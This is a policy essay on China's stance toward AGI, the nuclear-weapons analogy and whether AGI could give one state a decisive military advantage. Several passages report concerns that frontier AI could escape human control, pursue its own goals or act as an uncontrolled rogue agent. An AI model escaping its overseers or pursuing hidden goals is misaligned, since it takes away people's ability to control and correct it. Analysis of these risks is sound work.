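*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI. It concludes that the approach is "a messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never do so. He also argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into power, and might not always succeed. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and calls his method "informed speculation", so the study is a better guide to present policy than to what would happen after AGI arrives.

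The clearest official evidence of China's interest in AGI is a sentence in its 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, in which planners encourage work on robotics, AI agents and related fields and call on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the second meaning was a safe reading when Beijing used it in 2017. In 2026 the planners listed it separately from "general-purpose large models", so they presumably meant AGI. Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The verb "explore" is mild, AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and the sentence after the one mentioning AGI is about using models in industry.

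The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) goes further. It dates the state's interest to a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi presented breakthroughs at the frontier of AI as a source of national power. From 2020 the city of Beijing and several provinces started their own AGI initiatives, and in August 2025 the central government's "AI+" plan linked AGI to national modernisation targets. The earlier part of this history is weaker than the later part because of the ambiguity Qian describes. A local official who used the term in 2020 may only have wanted versatile software. Johnson also says that the central government gives equal weight to pursuing AGI and spreading AI through the economy, and thinks the two goals support each other.

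Many specialists think the economic goal matters far more. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, and described how Chinese laboratories redesign models to need less computing power. According to *American Affairs*, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an AGI race "powerful, yet misleading".

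Party writing offers some support for this. In the theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei described AI as a new "tool of production" and denied that China wanted to create a separate kind of mind. His essay is part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of articles on what people need as AI grows stronger. He warned that treating AI as mysterious or all-powerful could lead to strategic misjudgement. He also openly acknowledged China's weaknesses, including its dependence on foreign chips for training and its habit of following breakthroughs made elsewhere.

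Chinese leaders could have little interest in AGI and still care about AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says AI is "far and away" the technology they care about most. They value it because it could improve a huge number of industries. Stokes concludes that Beijing wants AGI explored but has set its firmest targets for deployment, and Sheehan's account fits that better than it fits either extreme. The sentence in the Five-Year Plan is about research and industry, so it is not evidence that Beijing wants AGI as a weapon.

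### What Chinese laboratories are building

Chinese laboratories are keener on AGI than the state is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he puts long-term AGI ahead of profit, according to a transcript of a four-hour meeting that the state-owned outlet Yicai reported on (The Standard, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes that circulated in late July 2026. Bloomberg did not verify the leaked transcript, but its reporters had heard that Liang made a similar pledge to investors. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's backers include the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of the main funds Beijing uses to build up the industry.

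State investment in DeepSeek, which wants to build AGI, may suggest that the Chinese government wants AGI too. But the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL also invested, and a state fund might simply want a successful national champion. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open-source. If it did so with AGI, other governments could download it too, which would make a decisive strategic advantage less likely.

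Chinese researchers also tend to have a different machine in mind. At the leading American companies, the main theory is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model does the work of building a better one. Qian finds that Chinese researchers more often expect AGI to come from interaction with the physical world. Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Z.ai, describes a loop:

1. A model learns to handle language and images and to predict how the world will respond to its actions.
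2. It gets "hands and feet", usually a robot, and acts.
3. The results go back into training, and the improved model acts again.

This loop is much slower than one that runs inside a data centre. It also suits a country with many factories and robots but too few advanced chips, and Qian suspects the chip shortage helped produce the theory. Prominent exceptions include DeepSeek, which shows no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai itself, which treats coding agents as central.

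Some Chinese laboratories are doing much the same as American ones but have described it differently. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, but Chinese companies have since become less reticent. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

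Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, believes Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people think, though he calls himself an outlier. He also says they see themselves as fast followers, content to let American companies solve the hard problems of alignment and security first.

### The party's warnings

In his most prominent recent speech on AI, in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called AI a new engine of growth that should remain a trusted tool under human control, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). He also said its development should not be one country's "solo". State media present this position as compatible with national strength. The *Global Times* article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) cites the Chinese model Kimi K3 under a heading about building a foundation for governance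 "through strength at home".

Four months later *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published a much more alarmed article on the problems of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", that the article may express only the journal's view, and that it does not call for a slowdown.

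The *Qiushi* article is still some of the best evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but as something that could escape control. Party newspapers had already begun to treat superintelligence as a separate subject. Peng and Zeng (彭飞, 曾毅, 2026) discussed why the world was paying attention to it in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a *People's Daily* dialogue from January, and Peng contrasted people's enthusiasm for AGI with the way they talk about superintelligence. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve party control, which an AI that ignored its makers would also threaten.

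Qing Yuan's more conventional fears about military AI are that command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could make a conflict escalate quickly. PLA writers, by contrast, mostly present faster decisions as an advantage. *Qiushi* was writing about diplomacy and *PLA Daily* about winning wars, so neither represents China's whole position.

### Russia, US allies and India

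President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". No other head of state has said so bluntly that AI could give a decisive strategic advantage, and CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) quotes him to show how highly world leaders rate AI. But his remark is weak evidence of a Russian programme, and he was speaking of AI in general. Russia's documented military use of AI, such as the use against drones that US intelligence agencies noted in 2025, is more limited than his remark suggests. Russia does not need a frontier laboratory for such uses, because less advanced countries can easily adapt new AI tools for combat, as *Promethean Rivalry* notes.

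The same study counts several European leaders and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, among those who expect AI to have momentous effects. India, a US partner but not a treaty ally, is mainly worried about China. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) calls the PLA's intelligentization India's primary security challenge and explains it for Indian policymakers. Japan's defence ministry has funded similar research on Chinese doctrine.

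A Canadian think tank's *AI National Security Scenarios* lists relative military decline among the dangers of adopting AI too slowly. It also warns that adopting AI too widely could gradually displace human decision-making, that whoever controls AI could impose a global tyranny, and that the AI superpowers could go to war. These concerns reflect Canada's expectation that other countries will build the most powerful systems.

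Europe is in a similar position. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese essay on the state of AI worldwide, puts the European Union's fund for AI "gigafactories" at €20 billion and America's Stargate computing project at $500 billion. The comparison is rough, because Stargate is largely private and the European fund is meant to attract further investment, but it helps explain why a European government might care more about access to American or Chinese models than about reaching AGI first. None of this shows that the defence establishments of Britain, France or Israel, or NATO as an alliance, expect AGI to be militarily decisive. Their plans and purchases would be better evidence of that than leaders' speeches and think-tank scenarios.

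### How each side reads the other

Many Americans assume that Beijing shares their picture of AGI. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a China with superintelligence could destroy US cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep America permanently subservient. The Wire China reports that similar fears helped motivate the Biden administration's chip controls. Even Stokes, who doubts that AGI is Beijing's main aim, recommends that the United States hold an exercise on how to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. A Chinese official who read only those recommendations would have good reason to think that Washington considered AGI decisive.

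Chinese writers make the same kind of inference about the United States. Lu Chuanying compares the two countries' paths to AGI in a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. He treats a series of American orders and plans since 2019 as a strategy for leadership in AGI, but the titles he lists in China-US Focus refer only to artificial intelligence, and Hegseth's unclassified military strategy does not mention AGI. Lu may be reading AGI into documents about ordinary AI, as Johnson may be doing with Chinese ones.

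The two militaries' actions probably matter more than these theories. Zhou cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran, and concludes that Washington treats AI as an important tool of national security. In April 2026 a commentary in the PLA's newspaper said that the Iran war had shown AI's "strategic value" and marked a "turning point", and that the PLA needed to embrace the technology. *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (Loosley, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s report of the commentary.

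PLA writers can thus use American targeting to argue for more AI, and American officers can use translations of those writers' articles to argue for the same. Neither side has to believe in AGI to make these arguments. It is less clear whether they change what China spends, since the PLA had committed itself to intelligentization years before the war.

Restrictions on technology have a similar effect. Qing Yuan complains that "certain countries" have turned AI into a security issue and repeatedly imposed export controls, which has damaged the trust needed for cooperation on military AI. Yang sees the restrictions as a reason to develop Chinese chips and software. Analysts in Washington see the resulting progress as a threat. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) presents research by Daniel Remler, who describes Chinese frontier models as a growing danger to American security. Remler also wants policymakers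 to stop thinking of AI as a race and to measure what Chinese systems can do, whoever is ahead. That would weaken the cycle somewhat, because policymakers would no longer automatically count a small Chinese gain as an American loss.

Qian reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side. Counting mentions of AGI in speeches and plans can overstate or understate intent, because officials may use the word for something ordinary and laboratories may automate AI research without using it. The computing power a laboratory uses for training and the capabilities of its models are better signs of intent, but they do not show what a government would do with AGI. Even direct talks can be read in two ways. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while the Chinese government's short record of the meeting gave little further detail.

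## How nuclear weapons and earlier military revolutions compare

American officials often describe the AI race as a second Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Historians know a great deal about what the bomb cost, how quickly rivals copied it and what its owners gained, so the comparison is easier to test than most claims about AGI.

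### What the bomb cost and what it changed

The United States had spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts this at roughly $20 billion in 1996 dollars, an average of $5 billion for each of the four devices built by that August. The total was about a third of what the country spent on tanks, and less than 1% of the cost of the war. Most of the money went on factories. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that 63% went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge plants separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.

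The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce, 125,000, counts only those employed at its peak. Because of turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war, or one American in 250. The Soviet project may have used about 600,000. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* converts the American spending to about $37 billion in today's money. Cameron Stanley's figure for private spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone is more than ten times as much.

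Nuclear weapons improved on earlier explosives mainly in energy per kilogram. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT. The best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 the best was 5 million times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

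The cost of destruction changed much less. AI Impacts finds no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post that uses its figures, estimates that the wartime bombs killed people about as cheaply as firebombing, even with the project's development costs included, and that they were ten times cheaper by 1950. In March 1945, 279 American bombers killed roughly as many people in Tokyo in one night as a single aircraft did at Hiroshima five months later. Because one aircraft was now enough, Brodie thought a defence that stopped most attackers would still fail.

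Even so, the first bombs could not destroy a country. The economic historian Adam Tooze wrote in a *Financial Times* column in October 2026 that they could wreck cities but not whole civilisations, and that the danger to humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Jervis's theory of the nuclear revolution describes the later period, when both superpowers had thermonuclear weapons and missiles to carry them. So "AGI is like the bomb" could mean that AGI resembles the weapon of 1945, which ended a war Japan was already losing, or the arsenals of the 1960s, which made a major war between the countries that held them close to suicidal. The second is a much stronger claim, and nuclear weapons themselves took well over a decade to have that effect.

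Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly partly because work on them started late. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that a few years before 1945, not even physicists generally thought such weapons possible. Once governments took the idea seriously, they quickly decided it was worth a significant share of national income. AI, by contrast, has been a research field since the 1950s, and companies now openly spend enormous sums to reach AGI. A jump on the scale of 1945 is less likely when so many people are already looking for every small improvement, though it is not ruled out.

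Grace adds that people who expect a sudden leap in AI are often thinking of a different nuclear event, the start of a chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes an average of *k* others to split. If *k* is 0.9, one split leads to about ten in total and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the number of splits per generation grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 generations. A small change in the material can therefore turn an inert pile into a violently reactive one. AI progress could sustain itself in a similar way if each improvement that AI makes to AI research led to more than one further improvement of the same size. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI speeds up research 1.7-fold, but people and new chips still contribute much of the progress, so the estimate doesn't show that the process could sustain itself.

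### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. No other state has ever been the only one with an absolute weapon, so this period is the closest historical test of the idea that the first state to build AGI could dictate to everyone else.

The United States had very few bombs for most of those four years. David Alan Rosenberg, a historian of American nuclear planning, found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the stockpile held two weapons at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. None was ready to drop, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Until 1948, only about thirty bombers could carry them. The stockpile passed 100 around the time the monopoly ended.

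American planners doubted that even a much larger attack would defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. They expected the bombing to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender. They thought Soviet forces could still overrun much of Western Europe.

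The bomb also gave American diplomats less leverage than they had hoped. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked his American counterpart whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and conceded almost nothing. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that summer Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. It broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

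In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, gives one common explanation, that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had no reason to accept an agreement that would stop him from building his own bomb when the American nuclear monopoly had given him a reason to build one.

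David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concludes that the American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. The monopoly may also have given the Truman administration the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in 1949. It is hard to say how much it deterred Stalin, since there is little sign that he planned to invade.

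The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years but could not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. This counts against the claim that the first state with AGI would dominate its rivals, though it does not settle the matter. Truman had few bombs and strong moral and political reasons not to use them, and a bomb can only destroy. A state with AGI might be able to use it every day for espionage, industry or weapons research without killing anyone. People who expect AGI to bring dominance therefore need to show that such uses would add up to it before a rival could copy them.

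### Tanks, carriers and guided bombs

Armed forces usually take much longer to benefit from a new weapon than they did with the atomic bomb. The table compares the bomb with three cases that writers on military revolutions often cite.

| Technology | First used in war | First decisive success | Main early beneficiary | How rivals caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1916, by Britain | 1940, in France | Germany | The Soviet Union and the United States mastered armoured offensives within two to four years |
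| Aircraft carrier | 1918, by Britain | 1941–42, in the Pacific | Japan, then the United States | Few other states ever built a comparable fleet |
| Laser-guided bomb | 1968, by the United States | 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait | United States | Russia first fired long-range cruise missiles from ships in combat in 2015 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945, by the United States | 1945, in Japan | United States | The Soviet Union tested a copy in four years |

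In 1940 Germany attacked France with fewer tanks, about 2,440 against roughly 3,250 by the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's count, and they were generally no better than the French ones. But Germany had put its tanks in ten armoured divisions with radios, motorised infantry and air support, while France had spread many of its tanks among slower infantry units. France asked for an armistice within six weeks. The Soviet army had worked out similar methods in the 1930s, but Stalin killed many of the officers who understood them, and the army had to relearn them under attack. By November 1942 it could surround a German army at Stalingrad.

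Britain also led in carriers at first, with the first full-length flight deck in 1918. But it gave control of naval aircraft to the Royal Air Force, which had other priorities, and British carriers entered the Second World War with outdated planes. The Japanese navy learned to use carriers as a single striking force and sent six of them to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japan held its lead for six months, until American dive-bombers sank four of the six at Midway in June 1942. The United States then built carriers much faster than Japan could replace its losses.

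Precision weapons had their first large success in 1972, when laser-guided bombs brought down a bridge in North Vietnam that had survived hundreds of earlier attacks. American forces first combined them with stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and a plan for attacking a whole country at once 19 years later, in the Gulf War of 1991. Even then, only about 8% of the munitions American aircraft dropped were guided. Krepinevich had this war in mind when he gave his cautious verdict in 1992.

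The gap between first use and decisive success was 22 to 25 years in all three cases. Part of that gap was coincidence, because the great powers fought no war with each other from 1918 to 1939 in which they could try out tanks or carriers. A race to AGI during a war might go faster, as the Manhattan Project did. The cases also leave out weapons that experts wrongly expected to be revolutionary, so they overstate how often a new technology succeeds.

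The histories of the tank and the aircraft carrier count against one assumption in talk of an AGI race, that whoever gets there first will gain the most. Britain was first with both, but other countries made better use of them.

### What decides who benefits

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked on technology policy at the Pentagon, tried to explain this pattern in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs, including whether armed forces can buy the equipment on a civilian market, and on how much an organisation has to change to use it.

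Nuclear weapons were expensive, but air forces that already had bombers could integrate them fairly easily. Horowitz expects such innovations to favour rich, established powers. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. New groups took it up, while several older ones with settled habits did not. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, so very few navies adopted them and the leaders kept their advantage for a long time.

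AI fits neither category neatly, because training a frontier model is extremely expensive but using or copying one can be cheap. If armed forces must also reorganise to get military value from AI, the state whose companies reach AGI first could lose the benefit, as Britain did, to a state that adapts faster. Hegseth's order to redesign procedures around AI suggests that he sees this danger. Horowitz himself does not think AI is the equivalent of a nuclear weapon. He and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that rules designed for a weapon do not suit a general-purpose technology.

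Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, gives methods even more weight. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), an article on the Gulf War, he tried to explain why the coalition lost so few people. About 240 of its 795,000 troops died in the fighting, a rate less than a twentieth of Germany's in the invasions of Poland and France. Most observers credited American technology. Biddle examined the tank battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February 1991, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed much of an Iraqi armoured brigade. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their vehicles, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells. They had also posted too few lookouts.

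Biddle used computer simulations to change one factor at a time. When he gave the Iraqis better positions and better warning, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept their advanced sights and guns. Losses also rose when he took away the American technology and left the Iraqi mistakes in place. He concluded that the technology had let the Americans exploit errors that a skilled enemy would not have made. In *Military Power* (2004) he extended the argument to the period since 1918. Armies that disperse, hide, use cover and coordinate small units with artillery have been able to survive much more firepower than armies that do not.

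If Biddle is right, better AI targeting will be far more effective against unskilled opponents than against competent ones, so the campaign against Iran could be a poor guide to a war with China. But his evidence comes from ground combat, and nuclear weapons are the obvious exception to his theory, because camouflage and training can't save a city from a hydrogen bomb. A decisive weapon made possible by AGI would also have to work regardless of the opponent's skill.

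Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think that both the bomb and the carrier are the wrong comparison. In *Engines of Power* (2023) they study electricity, and argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces in three ways that narrower inventions do not:

- They change many military activities at once, from communications to propulsion.
- Their main effects arrive late, after people have developed other inventions and skills to go with them.
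- Much of their effect is indirect, because a more productive economy can equip and supply larger forces.

On this theory, states with a broad industrial base in the technology gain the greatest military benefit. Electricity became essential to modern armies gradually, with no single decisive event. Navies fitted electric searchlights in the late nineteenth century, ships used wireless in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and radar arrived only in the 1930s. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* notes that every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private firms developed and spread it, and governments mostly bought it as customers.

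Electricity is a good comparison for today's AI, and it fits the view that Beijing's planners seem to favour. It is a weaker comparison for AGI. People spent decades redesigning factories around electric motors, because the motors could not do that work themselves. An AI as capable as a skilled person could do part of the equivalent work for an army, by rewriting software, planning logistics or training staff. Armies would still have to build equipment, test it and decide whom to trust with it, and none of that speeds up automatically. Whether the comparison holds for AGI probably depends mainly on how much of the delay in adopting a new technology comes from thinking and how much from building and persuading.

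### AI and the bomb, point by point

The arrival of AGI would be harder to recognise than that of nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake, and American aircraft found radioactive traces of the first Soviet test within days. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. AGI has no equivalent of the first test. The essay predicts that people will accept only gradually that AGI exists, and governments might argue for months about whether a rival had it. This matters for any state's plan to gain power by having AGI, because a state cannot intimidate rivals with an advantage they cannot see.

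Governments could control the bomb by controlling scarce materials, because a country without enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build one, whatever its scientists know. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Hatz reports that many researchers want to control chips in a similar way, because chips are physical objects and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre is harder to find than a hidden store of uranium. Each bomb also uses up its own material, while a trained model can be copied any number of times, so chip controls can slow a rival down but cannot recover a leaked model.

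Agents inside the Manhattan Project gave Moscow detailed plans for the atomic bomb, and the first Soviet device closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. Even with those plans, the Soviet Union needed four years to find uranium and build reactors. By contrast, whoever steals an AI model's weights has most of what they need apart from the computers to run them. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, draws on the wartime leaks to argue that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind powerful AI would get out and rival teams would stay close behind. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three writers connected with the Los Alamos laboratory, also think in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that it seems impossible at the moment to keep others from gaining access to AI's insights.

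The US government owned the Manhattan Project. Companies such as DuPont and Chrysler built equipment and factories for it, but the army was in charge, and only a few members of Congress knew about it. AI, by contrast, comes from private firms competing for customers. When the Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission, a plan to apply AI to science, with the Manhattan Project, a commentary in the South China Morning Post replied that the American state had gone from owner to tenant. Tooze (2026) considers ownership the main difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development. In *Against historic normalization*, he contrasts the bombmakers of the 1940s with "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

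Tooze may exaggerate the contrast. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, and private contractors received a large share of that money. They too had reasons to keep Washington alarmed. Control of the two technologies still differs. Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to decide when to release a model, and argues that in both cases too much depends on one person. But the harm from a release comes later and less directly, through what users do with the model.

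Unlike AI, a nuclear weapon has a single military purpose and cannot be downloaded. *The Trouble with the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that Gibbons quotes, finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. To illustrate what general use could mean for security, Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of six mathematicians might take a year and about $1 million to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes, for a few hundred dollars. Most of these ideas would be worse, but one success is enough when answers are easy to check.

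AI has many uses, which makes it harder to control than the bomb but also more useful to a state that has it. The American nuclear monopoly achieved so little partly because Truman could not use the bomb to supply Berlin or win an argument in London. An AGI might help with both. This is the best reason to think a monopoly on AGI could be worth more than one on the bomb, though AGI's many uses also give others more reasons and more ways to copy it.

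Within a few days, Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the bomb could do. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that AI will spread more slowly, and uses Ding's work to argue that a state's ability to absorb a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's security research centre, likens the harm from AI more to the slow, cascading damage of a nuclear winter than to a nuclear strike. It also warns that treating AI as a sudden, total threat could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race dangerous. Both pieces describe gradual adoption, but the Modern War Institute essay accepts that the nuclear comparison would look compelling if superintelligence produced a wonder weapon able to disable an enemy's command systems.

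The last difference is that an AGI might pursue goals of its own, which a bomb cannot do even if it goes off by accident or falls into the wrong hands. The Modern War Institute essay points out that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, whereas the owner of a superintelligent system also has to control the system. Generous and colleagues go further and treat a rogue AI as a new kind of enemy, which could have unfamiliar motives and might be impossible to deter. A state that won a race to AGI might not know whether the system would act in its interests, a doubt the United States never had about the bomb in 1945.

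### Is a partial analogy still useful?

Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. She finds that researchers use it not only to copy nuclear policy directly, as she says critics often assume, but also in other ways. They take precise terms from deterrence theory to describe how rivals might threaten each other, and they learn what to avoid from failures such as the Baruch Plan. And because serious people once proposed giving control of atomic energy to an international body, equally drastic ideas for AI are easier to discuss today.

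Hatz's defence of the nuclear comparison is most convincing when she draws on failures, because this argument does not require AI to resemble the bomb closely. She cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the failed Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. It would be risky to assume that Washington and Beijing could reach a similar agreement on AGI while either still hoped to win. Hatz acknowledges that there is only one nuclear age to learn from, and that AI changes so fast that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers have finished studying the current one.

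Her argument applies less well to the way governments use the analogy. A phrase like "Manhattan Project 2" makes a race sound necessary and suggests that the right side will win it. It also leaves out how little the United States gained in the four years after it won the nuclear race. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that much of the analogy's popularity comes from people in the AI industry, including Altman, who has suggested an AI regulator modelled on the one for nuclear power plants. Tooze reports a widespread suspicion that the companies' warnings are meant to bring in rules that protect them from competitors. Such motives don't make the comparison false, but they are a reason to ask which part of nuclear history a speaker means.

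The part of the nuclear comparison that analysts choose also affects which policy looks urgent. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), two nuclear policy specialists discuss non-proliferation, the long record of non-use, and verification. They argue that with both AI and nuclear weapons, the harder and more pressing task for governments is to control the technology at home before they attempt international agreements. Congress settled domestic control of nuclear weapons in 1946 by putting atomic energy under a civilian commission, but the United States has not settled who controls AI, and companies still own the most capable systems.

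## How AGI could, or could not, give one state a decisive military advantage

The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington less power than it had hoped for, partly because a bomb has so few uses. AGI would have many, and since 2024 several writers have tried to work out which could let one state dominate others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that even a small lead in AI could become decisive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, report one of his examples, in which superintelligent AI uses sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them.

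Jim Mitre of RAND took a more cautious version to the Senate in March 2025, before a subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, who introduced his bill for an AGI committee four months later. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd and said that AGI might:

- produce a "wonder weapon" that gives the first state to have it a large advantage
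- shift the balance of power more broadly, by changing how armed forces and economies work
- help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction
- act as an independent agent that nobody controls
- cause instability while states and companies race to build it

Only the first two would put one state ahead of the rest. Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS also lists five: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects of the other four. The list covers losses as well as gains, since a state that lost control of its AGI would become weaker.

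In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale gives the most exact definition of a decisive strategic advantage: the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By that standard, better tanks or a bigger economy count only if they help to defeat nuclear retaliation.

In this debate, it is easy to assume that AGI has whatever powers one's argument requires. The political scientist James Fearon complains about this in his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, no defence is possible and there is little left to discuss. He proposes some limits. AGI cannot predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private, or forecast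 a unique event that depends on millions of interactions nobody can observe. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake is to underrate AI, and the second most common is to assume it is godlike. One way to avoid both mistakes is to examine each step that a proposed advantage would require.

### Faster weapons research

A state with AGI could run millions of copies of it as scientists and engineers. They would design better missiles, sensors or materials. Factories would then build these, and the armed forces would test them and learn to use them. The advantage would be decisive only if all this happened before rivals copied the designs or found a way to counter them.

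*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates how disruptive this could be. In its example, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, so by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one was first deployed, sensor science would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers expected at the end of its service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows a real weakness in long procurement programmes.

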